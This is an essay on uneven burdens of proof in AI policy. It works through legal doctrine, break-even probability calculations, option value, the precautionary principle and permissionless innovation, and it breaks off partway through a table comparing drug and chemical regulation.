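# Uneven Burdens of Proof in AI Policy

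## What a burden of proof is and when it is uneven

A burden of proof is the duty to persuade the decision-maker. The party that carries it loses if its evidence falls short, even if the other side offers none. Courts assign this burden by rule. Politicians and regulators also assign it, usually without saying so, whenever they must decide about a hazard that nobody yet understands well.

Much of the argument over AI policy is about who has to prove what. The argument is sharpest over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the worst harms people fear from these models have no track record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on such future risks as a mix of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. New models also replace old ones within months, and developers hold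 most of the data.

An invented case from a small town shows the parts of the problem more plainly. Parents ask the town council for a speed limit of 20 miles an hour on the road past a school. The council answers that it cannot act on fears and needs an accident study first. The parents raise the money, an engineer counts cars and near misses for a year, and the council adopts the limit. Two years later some drivers complain that it slows them down, and the council votes the same evening to remove the signs, without anyone asking for a study. Even so, when a parent objects, a councillor replies that the council goes by the evidence.

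### The four parts of a burden

The councillor's word "evidence" covers four separate matters. The burden of proof settles who must persuade. The burden of production settles who must supply evidence on a point, and it can fall on somebody else. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. The default is what happens if nobody meets the burden. In the town, the two votes compare like this:

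| | Installing the limit | Removing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must persuade | The parents | Whoever wants to keep the limit |
| Who must supply evidence | The parents | Nobody on the drivers' side |
| How strong it must be | A year-long accident study | A few complaints |
| What happens if it falls short | No limit | No limit |

In the bottom row, the council's default was the same on both evenings, although the signs were up on only one of them.

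The legal paper *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (Solum 1994) divides what people loosely call the burden of proof into a burden of production and a burden of persuasion. It splits the burden of persuasion into the standard of proof and the risk of losing if one fails to meet it. These distinctions matter only when jurors are uncertain what happened. Jurors who know nothing relevant rule against whoever carries the burden. If they have some evidence but are not sure, they apply the standard. For example, a claimant who must show that something is more likely than not loses if the jurors put the chance at exactly even.

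*Presuming and Pleading* (Cleary, 1959) recounts a shipping case in which the burden of proof determined who paid. During the First World War, a ship's owners insured it with one underwriter against enemy action and with another against perils of the sea other than enemy action. The ship was lost, and there was no evidence of the cause. The English court held that the owners had to prove enemy action to collect on the first policy. On the second, they had to prove only the loss, and the underwriter had to prove enemy action to avoid paying. The second underwriter therefore had to pay, since no one could prove enemy action.

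A high standard of proof does not determine who should bring the evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier 1997) shows this with an example, using "burden of proof" for what is here called the burden of production. Suppose both sides in a negligence suit have the same undisputed videotape and know what is on it, and both expect the defendant to lose if nobody plays it. If the defendant then doesn't play it, the court can infer that the tape shows negligence, whether it requires 1 percent confidence or 99 percent to find the defendant negligent.

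*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) also distinguishes the burden of having evidence from the burden of showing it. If the councillors knew that a new bypass had emptied the road, they had a reason to remove the limit, and the parents' complaint would be that nobody made the councillors state it. The complaint is more serious if the councillors knew of no such reason.

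### Two kinds of mistake

The council can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is acting against a hazard that is not real, which here means slowing drivers on a road that was already safe. A false negative is failing to act against a real hazard, which here means that a car hits a child whom the limit would have protected. Both mistakes are possible on both evenings. Taking down signs that were working is a false negative, just as never putting them up would have been.

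If the evidence stays the same, the council can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. A stricter standard for new limits prevents some pointless limits but leaves more of the dangerous roads without one. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, but gathering it takes time, and the road had no limit during the year the engineer spent counting.

Chief Justice Burger (1979) set out the same logic for the US Supreme Court in *Addington v. Texas*. He described a standard of proof as dividing the risk of error between the parties. In an ordinary suit over money, the claimant needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so the two sides share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so society takes on nearly all of the risk. *Addington* fell between these two kinds of case, because a mother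 had petitioned to have her son committed indefinitely to a mental hospital. The court held that the standard used in money suits was too weak, since wrongly confining the son could injure him far more than wrongly releasing him could harm the state.

The Court also declined to require the criminal standard. Burger reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis is rarely that certain, so juries might have to turn away many patients who badly needed care. In the town, too, a standard that no available evidence could meet decides the matter in advance. If the school road has a serious crash only once in ten years, a council that requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt from that road alone has rejected the speed limit before the engineer collects any data.

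### When a burden is uneven

*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) defines carrying a heavier burden of proof than an opponent as owing better evidence or better arguments. In policy, the comparison is usually between adopting and removing the same safeguard, meaning a rule, test, duty or technical measure for reducing a risk. The burden is uneven if one of these decisions requires more evidence than the other. Removing a safeguard here includes delaying, weakening or blocking it, as well as repealing it.

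A burden of proof can look uneven when it is even. A scientist with a new theory usually has more work to do than colleagues who defend the accepted one, but Dare and Kingsbury point out that this may be because the evidence for the accepted theory has already been gathered. In that case, both sides face the same demand, and one of them met it earlier. If the council had asked the drivers for a study to counter the engineer's, the burden would still have been even, although the drivers would have had more to do that evening than the parents.

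The grammar of a claim doesn't show who should have to prove it. Almost any claim can be put in a positive or a negative form, so Cleary dismisses the saying that nobody has to prove a negative as a play on words. "The road is dangerous" and "the road is not safe", for example, raise the same question. Cleary illustrates what happens when wording decides the burden with two dog-bite statutes. Under the Massachusetts statute, a court required a plaintiff aged two and a quarter to prove that the child had not been teasing or tormenting the dog. The Kentucky statute listed its exceptions in a separate clause after the main rule, so the victim could start a case by alleging a bite and naming the owner, and the owner had to raise the exceptions. Cleary doubts that anyone had planned the difference.

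### Three reasons for asking more of one side

The status quo reason is that whoever wants a change must prove its worth. Richard Whately gave the classic statement of this in *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836), arguing that a change is not a good in itself, so "he who demands a change should show cause for it". He added that such a presumption is not an estimate of probability. Presuming an accused man innocent means that his accusers have to make their case before he has to answer it, not that most accused men are innocent.

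This makes some sense, because people plan around existing rules and any change has drawbacks. But it can also prolong a mistake. Doctors long took excess stomach acid as the default explanation of ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report in 1983 that a bacterium was involved, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept until 1994 that antibiotics should be the default treatment. Dare and Kingsbury think the profession put too heavy a burden of proof on Marshall and Warren, though they accept that doctors had some reason to wait if, as one critic argues, the existing drugs were safe and effective.

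A burden of proof can be uneven because of the stakes, since we should guard more against the worse mistake. In Dare and Kingsbury's example, a handyman's ladder is too short to clean a householder's gutters, so the householder offers him another. The householder should have to show that the ladder is safe, and the handyman should not have to show that it is dangerous. Rejecting a safe ladder would leave the gutters dirty, while using a dangerous one could kill him. Aijaz and colleagues attribute the unevenness to this difference in how bad the two mistakes are, and they test the idea on a case with no such difference. Someone late for an appointment comes to a fork in the road, where a wrong turn is equally bad in either direction, so neither direction needs more evidence than the other. We have to calculate how much evidence a given difference justifies.

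Then there is access: whoever holds the facts should produce them. Most criminal law puts the burden on the state, but Dare and Kingsbury note that income tax law in most jurisdictions puts it on the taxpayer, who keeps the records. Hay and Spier give the reason a precise form. The side with the burden of production will spend money on evidence only when the evidence favours it, and the other side will spend nothing. To keep the expected cost of evidence down, a court should therefore burden the claimant only if

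*p* × (claimant's cost of proof) < (1 − *p*) × (defendant's cost of proof),

where *p* is the probability that the claimant is right. Suppose that the town's roads office can pull its crash records for $500, and that the parents must pay an engineer $10,000 to establish the same facts. Burdening the parents is then the cheaper course only if the chance that the road is dangerous is below about 5 percent. The formula counts the cost of evidence and leaves out the harm from a wrong decision, so it bears on who should fetch the facts and says little about who should lose if they remain unclear.

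The party with better access to the evidence can also have less motive to disclose it. The seller of a used car knows far more about it than the buyer, yet the traditional rule leaves the checking to the buyer. Dare and Kingsbury explain this by noting that the seller has every reason to keep quiet and the buyer has every reason to look. Courts also don't consistently place the burden on the party with better access. Cleary observes that people generally know most about their own wrongdoing, but their victims usually have to prove it. Solum considers the further difficulty of a company that shreds the relevant files under a routine policy. A court might presume that the files were unfavourable and shift the burden to the company, which gives record holders a reason to keep their files.

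### The council's defence

The council cannot justify both of its votes by appealing to the status quo. When the parents first came, the road had no limit, so a presumption against change made it fair to ask them for a case. Two years later the limit was in place and the drivers wanted the change, so by the same presumption the drivers should have had to make the case. Whately applied the presumption in both directions. He wrote that the burden lay on those who preached Christianity when it was new, and on those who denied it once it was established.

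Whately also offers a better reply. Someone who proposes to lift a restriction can answer the presumption against change with an opposing presumption that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders have to show it is necessary. This would produce the council's pattern, in which the parents carry the burden on both evenings.

But the parents had already met that burden with a study the council had demanded, and unless the road had changed, the study still met it. Whately's presumption also gives way where the restriction prevents some greater evil. To find out whether it does, the council has to compare minutes lost by drivers with injuries to children, which means arguing from stakes. It might win that argument if the road is very busy and the danger very small, but it would have to say how large it takes each harm to be. On the face of it, the stakes favour asking for more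 evidence before the signs come down than before they go up.

Access to evidence does not justify the council's uneven burden of proof either, because its own roads office had the crash records throughout and could have brought them to both meetings for $500.

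## How much evidence a decision needs

Once the council has put a size on each harm, it can work out how much evidence to ask for. The calculation is the same for a speed limit as for a testing rule on AI models. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* whether or not the hazard is real. If the hazard is real, the safeguard prevents a loss of *B*, and otherwise it prevents nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, given all the evidence so far. The expected benefit of the safeguard is then *p* × *B*, and the safeguard is worth having when

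*p* × *B* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*B*.

The ratio *C*/*B* is the break-even probability. A safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million breaks even at 5 percent, so it can be worth having even if the hazard is probably not real. The precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of certainty is no reason to put off protection from serious harm, also supports protecting against uncertain hazards but doesn't set a probability threshold.

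*B* is the loss the safeguard would prevent, which may be much smaller than the loss the hazard would cause. If the hazard would do $1 billion of damage and the safeguard would prevent a fifth of it, *B* is $200 million. An opponent of the safeguard can therefore accept that the hazard is real and still argue that the safeguard would prevent little of the damage.

The same threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. A false positive wastes *C*. A false negative loses *B* but saves the cost of the safeguard, so it costs *B* − *C*. The safeguard is worth having when *p* × (*B* − *C*) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/*B*. In the example, a false positive costs $10 million and a false negative costs $190 million, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 190), or 5 percent. "More likely than not" is the right standard of proof only if both mistakes cost the same, and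 a 95 percent standard is right only if a false positive is 19 times as bad as a false negative.

### The same formula in law

Courts mostly use fixed standards of proof, and *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) argues that their reasons for doing so are poor. Kaplow imagines a doctor who operates only if the patient is more than 50 percent likely to have the disease. Nobody would accept that rule without knowing how much the surgery helps the sick and harms the healthy. High stakes alone don't justify a high standard either, because the break-even probability is still 5 percent if *C* and *B* both grow tenfold.

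The comparison with surgery fits some legal decisions better than others. When a court punishes past conduct, its standard of proof changes how people behave beforehand, and Kaplow derives a different rule for that. But licences, drug approvals and merger reviews are about what happens next. In Kaplow's model of these, an authority decides whether to prohibit an activity that may be harmful. Prohibiting a harmful one prevents harm *h* but gives up the benefit *b* to whoever wanted to do it. Prohibiting a harmless one just gives up *b*. If *b* is the same in both cases, the authority should be indifferent when

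*p* × (*h* − *b*) = (1 − *p*) × *b*, which simplifies to *p* = *b*/*h*.

This is the break-even formula, with the lost benefit as *C*, the cost of the safeguard. It explains why an examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous materials than of an ordinary motorist. Kaplow also notes that the prospect of refusal can discourage investment long before anyone applies, as in drug research. *C* should therefore include the lost benefits of projects that nobody starts, even though they are hard to count.

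### The cost of changing the rules

Adopting or removing a safeguard also has a cost, because officials have to write new guidance and companies have to reorganise. Suppose this cost, *K*, is the same in both directions. Adoption is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than *C* + *K*. Removal saves *C* but gives up *p* × *B* and costs *K*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is below (*C* − *K*)/*B*. With *K* at $2 million, a government should adopt the safeguard if *p* is above 6 percent, remove it if *p* is below 4 percent, and otherwise keep whatever is in place.

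Two governments could therefore agree that the hazard is 5 percent likely and reasonably have different rules. This puts Whately's presumption against change into numbers. The band is only two percentage points wide in this example, and it supports keeping an existing safeguard as much as it supports not adding a new one.

Now suppose that a legislator wants to be 95 percent certain of the hazard before adopting this safeguard. The figures above don't support that demand, so the legislator must believe that at least one of them is wrong. Changing one figure at a time gives three ways to reach 95 percent:

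| What the legislator believes | Adopt above | Remove below |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 6% | 4% |
| The safeguard costs $188 million, not $10 million | 95% | 93% |
| It prevents a loss of $12.6 million, not $200 million | 95% | 63% |
| Changing the rules costs $180 million, not $2 million | 95% | Never |

A legislator can consistently ask for strong proof before adopting a safeguard and weak proof before removing it. If the safeguard really costs $188 million, the legislator should remove it unless the hazard is at least 93 percent likely, so someone arguing for removal needs to show little more than a 7 percent chance that the hazard is not real. These standards are justified only if the safeguard costs nearly as much as it would save if the hazard is real. A high cost of changing the rules can't justify them, because it also increases the proof needed for removal.

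The legislator's belief about cost is also a factual claim. Someone who says a safeguard costs $188 million when the known figure is $10 million needs evidence for the other $178 million. Without that evidence, a demand for near-certainty about the hazard is based on a guess about the cost.

### The value of waiting

The calculation so far treats the decision as now or never. Waiting can be better if a decision is hard to undo and more evidence is coming. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this result in 1974 for the development of natural land, and so did Claude Henry. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar idea for business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains that a company usually can't get back the money it puts into a factory, but it can often wait for news about prices and costs before building.

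*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out the argument in a two-period model. Suppose that developing a valley now earns 20, and that in the second period development is equally likely to earn a further 100 or lose 60. Developing now has an expected value of 20 + 50 − 30 = 40. If the owner waits but learns nothing before the second period, the odds are the same and waiting is worth only 50 − 30 = 20. If the owner learns the outcome in time, they can choose to develop only if it will earn 100, so waiting is worth 50.

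The news adds 30 to the value of waiting, which equals the expected loss the owner avoids. Economists call this the quasi-option value. It doesn't always justify delay, since an owner who could earn more than 30 immediately should still develop now. Arrow and Fisher also noted that irreversibility counts against an action, but the action may still be worth taking.

Both sides of a dispute over AI can use this argument. Opponents of a law can say that legislators should wait until the hazard is clearer because they rarely repeal laws. Supporters can say that developers should wait to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) because nobody can recall every copy afterward. In climate policy, Pindyck (1998), *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, finds a reason to delay a rule, since power companies can't recover what they spend on scrubbers, and a reason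 to hurry, since greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time.

The case for delaying a rule can be strong. In one of Pindyck's models, society can permanently end emissions of a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost, while the damage from the pollutant keeps changing unpredictably. In this model, society should wait until the damage reaches some multiple of the ordinary break-even level. With a 4 percent discount rate, no trend in the damage and 20 percent annual volatility, the multiple is two. It rises with volatility.

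But this result assumes that nobody can undo the policy. If a legislature can repeal a testing rule, it risks only the money already spent and the cost of the repeal. Pindyck also reports Charles Kolstad's result for a pollutant that never disperses. If the policy has no unrecoverable cost, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start. If it has such a cost, uncertainty could favor either more or less pollution at the start. Anyone who argues for waiting therefore needs some evidence about whether the law or the harm is harder to reverse, and whether useful information will arrive soon.

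### Decisions that produce evidence

Sometimes information becomes available only if somebody acts. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is enough to sell. This strengthens the case for some drilling. They think uncertainty about environmental harm is usually different, because scientists can study the harm without letting the development go ahead.

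Safeguards can also produce evidence. If companies must report incidents, regulators learn how often things go wrong. If that information is worth $6 million in better decisions later, the government should adopt the safeguard when *p* is above 3 percent instead of 6, and remove it only when *p* is below 1 percent instead of 4. If leaving the safeguard out produces $6 million worth of information instead, perhaps because companies try things that the rule would have stopped, the thresholds rise to 9 and 7 percent. Some of this evidence may come from accidents, but *p* × *B* already includes their cost. If researchers can learn the same things in a laboratory with or without the safeguard, the thresholds don't change.

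The decision-maker may also be able to buy evidence before deciding. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between. In the running example, suppose a test costs $3 million, takes no time and is never wrong. Testing first is then best if the probability of the hazard is between about 1.6 and 75 percent.

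Delay narrows this wide range, which otherwise seems to favour asking for a study in most cases. Most studies take time, and if a tenth of the preventable loss happens before the result arrives, the upper threshold drops from 75 percent to about 28 percent. The parents who wanted a speed limit waited a year for their study, and the council never counted that delay as a drawback.

### Who decides that the evidence is strong enough

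Philosophers reached a similar conclusion about science. Evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The chance of such a mistake is now called inductive risk.

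Critics replied that scientists can avoid the problem by reporting the probability and letting others decide what to do. The break-even formula seems to allow this, with experts supplying *p* and politicians supplying *C* and *B*. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His argument is somewhat hasty, since the scientist can also report how uncertain the figure is.

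Dioxin research gives Rudner's side better support. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) examines a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, to rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Seven pathologists did the third count at the paper industry's request and settled their disagreements by majority vote. They couldn't work blind to the dose, because the livers of rats on higher doses showed other signs of poisoning. Calling a doubtful growth harmless raised the risk of a false negative, and so of regulators allowing too much dioxin, while calling it cancer risked needless costs for industry. After the third count, Maine relaxed its dioxin limits.

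These choices affect *p* before any politician sees it. They can also lead people to count the same caution twice. Suppose a pathologist calls every doubtful growth cancer because missing a real one would be worse, and a regulator then applies a low break-even probability for the same reason. The result is stricter than either intended. If the pathologist instead avoids false alarms and the regulator also demands near-certainty, the result is more lenient than either intended. It is safer for experts to say how they treated the doubtful cases, so that the decision-maker can weigh false alarms against missed dangers only once.

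Scientific convention can also hide a strict standard. Many researchers report an effect only if it is significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that a result at least that extreme would occur at most one time in twenty if there were no effect. This is different from being 95 percent sure that the effect is real. Douglas notes that the dioxin study had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a dose that caused cancer in one extra rat per hundred. A regulator who needs *p* to exceed 6 percent can't conclude from such a study that *p* is 6 percent or less.

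### When nobody trusts the probability

This assumes that somebody can estimate *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI well enough to guide governments. Car insurers estimate risks from past accidents, but AI has never caused anything comparable to extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from small ones, but nobody has a similar theory of how technology and governments will develop. Estimates therefore have to rest on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Specialist forecasters' median estimate was 0.38 percent, and three quarters of them estimated 1 percent or less.

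A good track record doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that produce them.

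I think they are right about the quality of these numbers.

A 3 percent estimate of the chance of extinction is far less well supported than an insurer's estimate of the chance of a car crash. Kaplow warns against letting "queasiness" about prior probabilities shape the rules for future conduct, since a doctor who reads a test must consider how common the disease is. But doctors can count past cases of a disease, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of extinction.

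Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about very large losses. If *B* has no limit, as some people believe is true of extinction, the break-even probability falls to zero and evidence no longer affects the decision. The formula is useful only if *B* has a limit and includes only the part of the loss that the safeguard would prevent.

Even a poor estimate can be enough for some decisions, because the decision-maker only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold. If a safeguard breaks even at 0.1 percent, the middle half of the experts' range and the forecasters' median are both above the threshold. If it breaks even at 20 percent, both groups' middle estimates are below it. The decision is harder when the threshold is between these values, as in the running example, where it is 6 percent. The experts' range then falls on both sides of the threshold, and most forecasters are well below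 it.

Another reply is to do without probabilities and use minimax regret, which means choosing the option that could turn out least badly compared with the best choice in hindsight. If the government adopts the safeguard and the hazard is not real, it wastes $12 million, including the cost of changing the rules. If it does nothing and the hazard is real, it is $188 million worse off than if it had adopted the safeguard. Minimax regret therefore favours adoption. But the same rule favours any safeguard that costs less than half of what it might save, even a defence against the alien invasion that Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of a risk governments sensibly ignore.

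The method is more reasonable when it uses a range of probabilities. Adopting the safeguard has an expected net cost of $11.5 million at the bottom of the experts' range, and not adopting it has an expected net cost of $12 million at the top. Adoption is very slightly better because the first cost is smaller. If *p* is at most 1 percent, as most of the forecasters thought, the government should not adopt the safeguard. The answer therefore depends on whose estimates are included, and a single extreme estimate can change it.

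Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. Many cheap safeguards could pass that test, especially those with other benefits, but as a general rule it would exclude every safeguard that is justified only because the hazard might be real. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay objected that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

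They defend the uneven burden on grounds of liberty, arguing that anyone who wants the state to restrict people's freedom must justify the estimates behind the restriction. This is a good reason to make supporters of a restriction present their case first. The argument is weaker for a duty to report incidents, which restricts developers much less than a ban on releasing a model. It also leaves out the people who would be harmed if the hazard were real, who may not have agreed to the risk.

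A legislature that refuses to estimate *p* still has to choose. If it declines to adopt the safeguard in the running example, it acts as though the hazard were less than 6 percent likely. If it repeals the safeguard, it acts as though the hazard were less than 4 percent likely. Unreliable forecasts are no better a reason to repeal the safeguard than to adopt it.

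## Putting the burden on the maker or on the regulator

Legislators who can't quantify a hazard can still decide in advance which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. They can make a company show that its product is safe enough to sell, or make a regulator show that the product is dangerous enough to restrict. Supporters of the first approach usually appeal to the precautionary principle, while supporters of the second often call it permissionless innovation, a phrase the American policy analyst Adam Thierer helped to popularise. Each name covers several different rules, which lawmakers have tried on drugs, chemicals and workplaces for decades.

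### Versions of the precautionary principle

A precursor of the precautionary principle entered German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports variations on the principle in at least fourteen international documents. The most quoted is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which says that governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

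This leaves the burden of proof on the regulator. An official who wants to limit a pesticide must still make a case. The manufacturer can no longer argue that the science isn't finished, but it can still argue that the damage would be minor or that the limit would cost too much.

Sunstein calls weak versions like this one a truism, since nobody sensible demands certainty before taking precautions. But he also cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that costly steps should wait for certainty about global warming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points to many cases in which people used the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulation despite some evidence of harm. A rule against that argument is worth having as long as people make it.

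In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger principle than Rio's. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. It puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent instead of the public. It drops Rio's limits to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures, although the participants asked decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including no action.

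The statement names no standard of proof, and as Sunstein observes, everything depends on what the proponent has to show. Running agreed toxicity tests is an ordinary business cost for a solvent maker, but nobody could sell a solvent if the maker had to rule out every possible harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this stricter reading as a misconception, but some campaigners have come close to it. A European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety should stop an activity.

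The strength of a version of the precautionary principle also depends on the remedy. The law professor Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein quotes, distinguishes a rule that uncertainty should not prevent regulation from rules that require a margin of safety, the best available technology or a ban. A government could demand little evidence before requiring a warning label and much more before imposing a ban. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that precautionary practices fall on a single scale from weak to strong.

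### The argument from ruin

The strictest standard of proof applies to the narrowest range of harms. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local. They reserve the precautionary principle for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction. Where ruin is possible, they require whoever proposes the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

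Part of their argument is about repetition. Suppose that a venture has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, and that people keep taking on ventures like it. The chance of surviving *n* of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 37 percent after 10,000 ventures and less than 1 percent after 50,000. A risk that looks reasonable once is therefore a bad habit. Taleb and colleagues also count the harm of ruin as infinite, because it lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. And they turn a common argument for waiting on its head. Someone who distrusts climate models should want more precaution, since a less reliable model leaves more room for extreme outcomes.

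The repetition argument is good, but it assumes that the risk doesn't fall. If engineers learn enough from each venture to halve the risk of the next one, the total chance of ruin stays below 2 in 10,000 however long they continue. A developer who wants to continue could reasonably be required to show that the risk is falling this way.

The assumption of infinite harm is harder to defend. If refusing a technology also carries some tiny chance of ruin, the expected loss is infinite either way, so comparing expected losses can't settle the choice. Taleb and colleagues try to exclude far-fetched cases. They argue that nobody has to worry that scratching their nose will end life on Earth, because nature has survived trillions of such small disturbances. That is a fair reply for actions with a long record, but a new technology has no such record. People still have to judge whether it has a credible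 route to ruin, and assuming infinite harm doesn't help them do so.

Their examples show how much depends on this judgement. They would use cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because scientists have studied the dangers and an accident's effects are mostly local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and already made up almost 90 percent of American maize in 2014. They don't accept that the chance of preventing famine justifies the risk, which they compare to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

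But they also hold that a lack of observed harm means little until a crop has a very long history, and farmers can't build that history without planting the crop. This standard settles the matter before anyone brings evidence, as would the criminal standard that Burger rejected for committing psychiatric patients. That may be the right result for a technology that really could cause ruin, so supporters of such a standard should have to show how the harm would spread, which takes less evidence than showing that it will.

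### Precautions carry risks too

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both acting and not acting. On his reading, they require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But any regulation can also create such a risk, so they forbid regulating too.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. The change might have saved over a hundred lives a year or as few as five. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that the expense would close some small water companies, and that their customers would then dig wells with even more arsenic in the water. Either limit could therefore leave some people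 drinking harmful amounts of arsenic. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give advice only because people look at one of the dangers and forget the other.

The usual reply is that few versions of the principle are this extreme. Most apply only to serious harm, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. But raising the threshold doesn't remove the contradiction, as Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. If a precaution's side effects are serious enough, and the evidence for them strong enough, to pass the same threshold, the principle still recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

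In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower rule that uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin alone can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, even if the second is 99 percent likely to yield 15.

Gardiner therefore applies it only if nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, the decision-makers care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. He has in mind choices like buying insurance against a house fire.

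Gardiner's rule avoids Sunstein's contradiction. But, as Steel complains, it doesn't cover most of the hard cases, since almost any sensible rule would recommend a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe. In the arsenic case, the cautious option costs a great deal and might make some people's water worse, so the rule doesn't settle what to do.

Steel's own answer is to keep the precautionary principle general but test each precaution against it. Under the principle, uncertainty must not be a reason for failing to act on a serious threat. Officials then set out a specific version by stating what harm they want to prevent, how much evidence is enough and what they will do about it. A precaution passes only if the version that recommends it does not also recommend against it. If several pass, officials should choose the cheapest.

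Suppose that a solvent causes tumours in rats and its likely replacement is untested. A rule against anything that might cause cancer would ban both, so it can't justify switching from one to the other. A rule against anything shown to cause tumours in animals would ban only the solvent. If tests later show that the replacement causes tumours too, that rule no longer supports the switch, and officials would have to consider other options, such as limiting exposure to both.

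A safeguard's supporters must examine its side effects by the same standard they apply to the hazard. It is fair to ask the same of people who want to remove a safeguard. If they accept speculative evidence about lost innovation, they can't dismiss evidence about the hazard because it is speculative.

### The case for permissionless innovation

Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) starts from the opposite default, that people may try out new technologies and business models unless somebody makes a compelling case that the result would be seriously harmful. If problems appear, courts can award damages, consumer agencies can punish fraud, and legislators can write rules for those specific problems.

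The best reason for this default is that nobody knows in advance what a technology is for. In 1995, the founders of an online auction site could not have proved that sellers would send strangers the goods they had paid for. They could only let people try, and add ratings and refunds as frauds appeared. If a licensing board had required proof first, it would have seen the frauds it prevented, but nobody would have known what was lost by keeping the market from opening. Thierer also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely by making small mistakes and recovering from them.

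Thierer allows for some precaution where the threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Taleb and colleagues credit progress to tinkering in which mistakes stay small. The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement is about who must show whether a given technology is low-risk, like an auction site, or potentially catastrophic.

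Waiting for problems works worse when the harm is slow or hard to trace. A buyer who receives an empty box knows within a week whom to blame, but a worker with leukaemia may have breathed a dozen chemicals over thirty years. The Wingspread participants complained that people in this position have to prove which product injured them. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker also has a reason not to check whether it causes harm.

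### What drug, chemical and workplace laws did

American and European laws have split the burden in several ways:

| | Who must persuade | Who pays for most of the data | What happens without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs since 1962 | The maker | The maker | The drug stays off the market |
| US industrial chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | The regulator | The regulator, unless it could justify a testing order | The chemical is sold anyway |
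| EU chemicals since 2007 | Usually the regulator | Makers and importers | Nobody may legally sell the chemical |
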